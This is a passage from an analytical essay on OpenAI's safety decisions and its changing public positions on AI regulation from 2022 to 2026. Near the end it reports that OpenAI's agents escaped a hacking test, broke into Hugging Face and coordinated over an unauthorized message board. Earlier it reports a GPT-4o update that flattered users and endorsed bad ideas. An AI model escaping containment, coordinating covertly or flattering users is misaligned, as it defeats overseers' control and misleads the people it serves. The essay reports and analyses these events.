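Each does better by racing, whether the other slows down (15 against 12) or races (10 against 4). Yet both would be better off under a law that slowed them both. A chief executive in that position would ask for the law and keep racing until it passed. If he valued the reduced danger at only 1 even when both slowed, he would get 9 from the law, less than the 10 he gets when both race, and would oppose it. Support for a binding slowdown is therefore some evidence of concern about safety, but only if the executive thinks the law might pass.

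In September 2026, new AI regulation was doubtful. The headline on ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) added that Trump and Congress were "not rushing to act". The companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, three years after the last set of voluntary commitments. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

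Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with a plan for legislation. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to develop the next one. The plan's central provision would let the government block training or a release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. The plan is close to what Altman had asked for in 2023.

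A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), rather than simply agreeing as Altman had in September. They wanted developers to adopt shared limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control in the process. Even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursued the goals people intended, might be impossible to control if it was far beyond people's understanding.

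That is a surprising commitment for a company that builds increasingly capable AI. It is also much harder to enforce than Amodei's plan, because an inspector can check whether a company waited 60 days, but there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter a machine is than people. Altman had the same problem in 2023, when he suggested persuasion as a trigger for licenses. Amodei's waiting period would apply to the next model, whereas Altman and Brockman's limit applies to superintelligence, and they thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the meantime. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

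Most of the November proposal is old. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested that developers agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. They had also warned, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted, that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would water down the focus on superintelligence. The newer idea is to cap capability itself, measured against people, rather than its rate of growth. Altman has not revived the licensing agency he described to Kennedy. In that respect, his 2026 position is closer to what OpenAI published after the 2023 hearing than to what he said at it.

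Events in 2026 better explain the timing. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and Altman dated the internal discussions to "recent weeks". There was also political pressure. The September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz thought that publicly choosing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. OpenAI had reason to speak up that month whether it was frightened or calculating.

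Support for a particular bill that imposed inconvenient duties on OpenAI would separate them. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it in the autumn of 2026, by a count that POGO cites, so OpenAI had many to choose from. In California, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked in 2025 for easier ways to comply with SB 53. It expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it, too late for its support to change much.

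## How safety arguments fared in OpenAI's own decisions

Premise 5 is that a company's public positions shift with the influence of safety arguments inside it, meaning how often and how much those arguments change its decisions. The useful cases are decisions that pitted safety against a launch date, scarce chips or secrecy and can be dated precisely enough to compare with the hearings.

### GPT-4, ChatGPT and the safety board

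OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, outside specialists tested it for dangerous abilities. They included the group that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Waiting was commercially risky, because ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model, became very popular during those months and Google was rushing to release a rival. The delay is the best evidence that safety arguments significantly influenced OpenAI's decisions before Altman first testified.

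Delaying GPT-4's release for safety work was less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. The company also used the time to make the model more accurate and better at following instructions, which customers would pay for. Microsoft put the model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tried an early version on Bing users in India in late 2022 without waiting for the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this and then confirmed it. The lapse was Microsoft's, but it showed that the board's review was weak protection, because a partner could skip it.

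OpenAI had released ChatGPT much less formally, on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was then on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie to him. ChatGPT used a model much like ones OpenAI already sold to developers, so the launch is better evidence of weak oversight than of safety staff objecting and being overruled.

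Toner made a more serious charge on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and pointed to an outside review of Altman's dismissal.

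Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which relays an account from The Verge. Altman had apparently described the same kind of board to Senator Kennedy in June 2023, when he wrote that models similar to existing ones could skip it. The model may therefore have qualified for an exemption, but Murati disputed that the lawyers had granted one.

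Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman rejected testimony at the trial that depicted him as dishonest. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so she is unlikely to have invented a story to get rid of him.

### A fifth of the computing power

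In July 2023, two months after the first hearing, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise required OpenAI to give something up, which Altman's request for licenses had not. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for products or for training its next model.

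*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got close to that share, citing six people familiar with the team's work. The team's quarterly computing budgets were far smaller than promised, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

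One of the sources said that nobody had ever defined the promise. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth, in which case OpenAI could not have broken the promise before 2027.

Even on the first reading, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI had 300 units a year later, 5 units would have been less than 2% of the total. This makes the refusals more significant, because keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew.

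Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman generally defends OpenAI's commercial side by arguing that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. On that view, revenue often helps safety. But by July 2023 the structure had already brought in billions from Microsoft, and the team responsible for the most distant and severe risks still couldn't get the chips.

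### Altman's removal in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had told Altman he was fired.

Whether safety concerns caused Altman's dismissal is still disputed. Sutskever had written the directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes him calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the dismissal, wrote at the time that the board had not acted over any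 specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman told the court much the same, and said he had not been trying to deceive anyone.

These accounts are closer than they look, because OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the job of stopping the company if it became dangerous, and directors can't do that job if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them. But nobody has shown that the directors tried to stop a particular product and lost, so the dismissal is poor evidence of how a safety argument fared against a launch. What happened to the Superalignment team afterward matters more. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse because Sutskever never returned to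 work after the crisis and nobody else on the team had his influence. A sixth said the trouble had been there from the start.

### Three departures in 2024

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes short of computing power. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company.

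According to Kahn, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They wanted to learn mainly by testing models under development and put less faith in theories about future ones. They did not dispute what Leike had said about the chips. OpenAI also argued that safety researchers would do better inside the main research group than "cloistered", as Holmes, a reporter at The Information, paraphrased it. That argument can be sincere, and researchers who work beside the engineers may influence more decisions, but they also lose a budget of their own and a leader whose only job is to argue for it.

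In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests did not find a catastrophic risk, so the launch may have been the right decision, but OpenAI evidently set the date first and made the tests fit it.

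Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left OpenAI by August 2024. In October, Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, also left, and OpenAI split the team up. His job had been to advise the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. He wrote that neither was, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He left mainly because he wanted to publish freely and be seen as independent, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. His exit is therefore much weaker evidence than Leike's that safety arguments lost inside the company, though critics often list the two together.

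OpenAI also added a safeguard in May 2024, a Safety and Security Committee that at first included Altman. In September, OpenAI removed him and gave the committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay a launch.

### The weeks before the Commerce hearing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. The Decoder linked the report to the new safety rules that OpenAI published four days later.

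OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tests that a program can score. It improved its models more often than in 2023, and a six-month review of each would have been out of date before it ended. But automation doesn't help much with dangers nobody has thought to look for, which a tester might find in the third month. A company that spent days on testing also had far more to lose from a government review than one that spent six months, so Altman's answer to Cruz about prior approval fits how OpenAI was working by then.

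OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

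When senators asked in 2023 what a licensing agency should test for, Altman named three dangerous abilities of AI models: copying themselves onto other computers, persuading people, and helping to create biological agents. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, only the last still had thresholds that could block a release. OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research subjects because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. It dropped persuasion because persuasion could not cause severe harm as the rules defined it, and said it would address it through its usage policies. Fortune (2025) described the result as a change from mandatory testing for disinformation to voluntary consideration.

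Each of these changes has a respectable reason. There is no agreed way to measure persuasion, for example, so a threshold for it would not protect anyone. Still, 23 days before Altman testified again, OpenAI had removed from its own binding tests two of the three dangers he had once wanted the law to test for.

The most disputed passage lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the critics. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one makes its minimum depend on the least careful company at the frontier. If that company had almost no safeguards,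 OpenAI could meet the condition with only slightly stronger ones. Altman used similar reasoning about foreign competitors when he answered Cruz in May.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised to keep publishing safety findings with each frontier model, and listed six recent releases that had come with them. Few companies published as much. But the day before the update, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

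The clearest case from that spring is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April. Users soon found that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, six days before Altman asked senators for light-touch regulation, OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because ordinary users in trials liked it, and it now called that the wrong decision.

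### Two cautious decisions that summer

Some evidence from the months after the hearing points the other way. On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first freely downloadable language model in years, saying the company needed more time for safety tests because nobody could recall the model once it was out. A strong Chinese competitor, Kimi K2, appeared the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own model, which it released on 5 August. Also in July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the product as "High" for biological risk and added the required safeguards, although it had no definite proof that the product had reached that level.

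Neither decision required much of OpenAI, since one took less than four weeks and the other didn't delay a launch. But they show that OpenAI sometimes applied its own rules when the evidence was uncertain, two months after its chief executive told Congress that requiring approval would be disastrous.

### The Hugging Face breach and the dismissals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety groups, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

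The breach matters here only for the decisions behind it. OpenAI's 2025 rules had warned that a model able to get past the company's isolation and monitoring could undermine its control over every other risk. METR studied how the agents behaved, so its work doesn't show who at OpenAI thought the isolation was good enough or whether anyone disagreed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, claims to know part of the answer. He wrote that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and disregarded red flags, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This is so far one side's allegation, but if the case proceeds, internal messages could show whether there were warnings and who rejected them.

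The handling of the investigation counts in OpenAI's favor. It published its own findings on the same day as METR, 26 August, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also took a risk by letting known critics read internal records of an embarrassing failure. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company still had not disclosed everything.

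Two weeks later Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' campaign page, calls the timing a public relations move and notes that an agreement with California already required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement explains why the foundation appointed someone, but it didn't require the foundation to choose a person likely to object to launches.

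OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October, less than three weeks after Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. A week later, the Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News.

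OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

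Both accounts could be true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. OpenAI would look better if it had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches than if it had let them off, but neither side has produced such a comparison. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a researcher who isn't sure what she may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less, and the three wrote that people had already begun to voice less disagreement inside the company.

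### A record made by people who left

Much of this evidence comes from former employees and directors, who are more likely to talk about the arguments they lost than the ones they won. Suppose safety staff have 20 disputes with product managers in a year and win ten. If outsiders hear about six of the defeats and one of the victories, they will think safety staff lost six out of seven disputes.

That bias alone would not make OpenAI appear to get worse over time if outsiders always heard about the same proportion of defeats. But that proportion probably rose in May 2024. Until then, departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticized the company. After Vox exposed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known of the provision, and would change it. OpenAI said it had never enforced the provision. If outsiders had heard about one defeat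 in ten under the agreements and six in ten afterward, complaints would have risen sixfold even if the company had not changed. So part of the increase in criticism in 2024 may have come from former employees being freer to speak.

Many of the critics also worked for rivals. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Sutskever and Murati each founded AI companies. OpenAI's defenders had interests too. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI executive who testified for the company, held a stake worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

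The trial didn't resolve these disputes. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported, and the jury never had to decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety because it found that Musk had sued too late. The company's most useful witness was Kolter, who chairs the committee that can delay launches. He testified, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", and said that about 200 people worked on safety there. He joined the board in August 2024, after OpenAI had refused the requests for chips and launched GPT-4o, so his experience doesn't contradict Leike's. His count also includes people who train models to answer properly and monitor their use, while Kokotajlo counted only those working on the long-term risks of AGI.

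These objections apply least to the rules of April 2025 and the account of the flattering update, because OpenAI published both itself. Both date from the weeks just before the second hearing, so they don't show how much weight OpenAI gave safety in 2023.

### Which changed first

| Period | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT launched without telling the board; GPT-4 held back for testing | Lobbying in Brussels against "high-risk" status |
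| May to December 2023 | Computing power promised to Superalignment, then refused; directors who dismissed Altman lose their seats | Altman asks for licenses; OpenAI makes voluntary commitments |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o tested in about a week; Superalignment disbanded | OpenAI signs voluntary commitments in Seoul |
| August to October 2024 | AGI Readiness team split up | OpenAI opposes California's SB 1047 |
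| April and May 2025 | Testing time cut to days; two of Altman's three dangers lose their thresholds | Altman drops the agency and calls prior approval "disastrous" |
| July and August 2025 | Open model delayed for tests; biological safeguards added | OpenAI asks California for easier ways to comply |
| July to October 2026 | Outside investigators admitted; three safety researchers dismissed | Altman backs a slowdown |

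OpenAI's managers were turning down Superalignment's requests by the end of 2023 at the latest, before the company's rhetoric changed. OpenAI first opposed a binding American safety bill about eight months later, and Altman publicly dropped his proposal for an agency eight months after that. If the dissenting source is right that the team was short of chips from the beginning, the refusals started within weeks of Altman's written answers supporting licensing.

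This order is what one would expect if safety lost influence after the first hearing and the company's public positions later followed, but safety may also have had little influence from the start. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government, which dates them to late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT without the board's knowledge. The testing of GPT-4 is the main evidence that safety once had more influence, but it was a single decision with partly commercial benefits, which is too little to prove a decline.

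Premise 5 holds only loosely, because OpenAI's testimony and decisions did not always match. In the second half of 2023, the company asked for strict regulation of future AI while refusing chips to the team it had set up to make that AI safe. The two matched in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI shortened its tests and cut the number of binding thresholds in April, then asked for lighter rules in May. They diverged again in July 2025, when it delayed a model for safety tests soon after that request, and perhaps in the autumn of 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers within weeks of endorsing a slowdown. Altman's 2023 testimony would have led a listener to expect safety arguments to fare better inside OpenAI than they soon did. The refusals of chips that followed were a better guide to what he would say in 2025.
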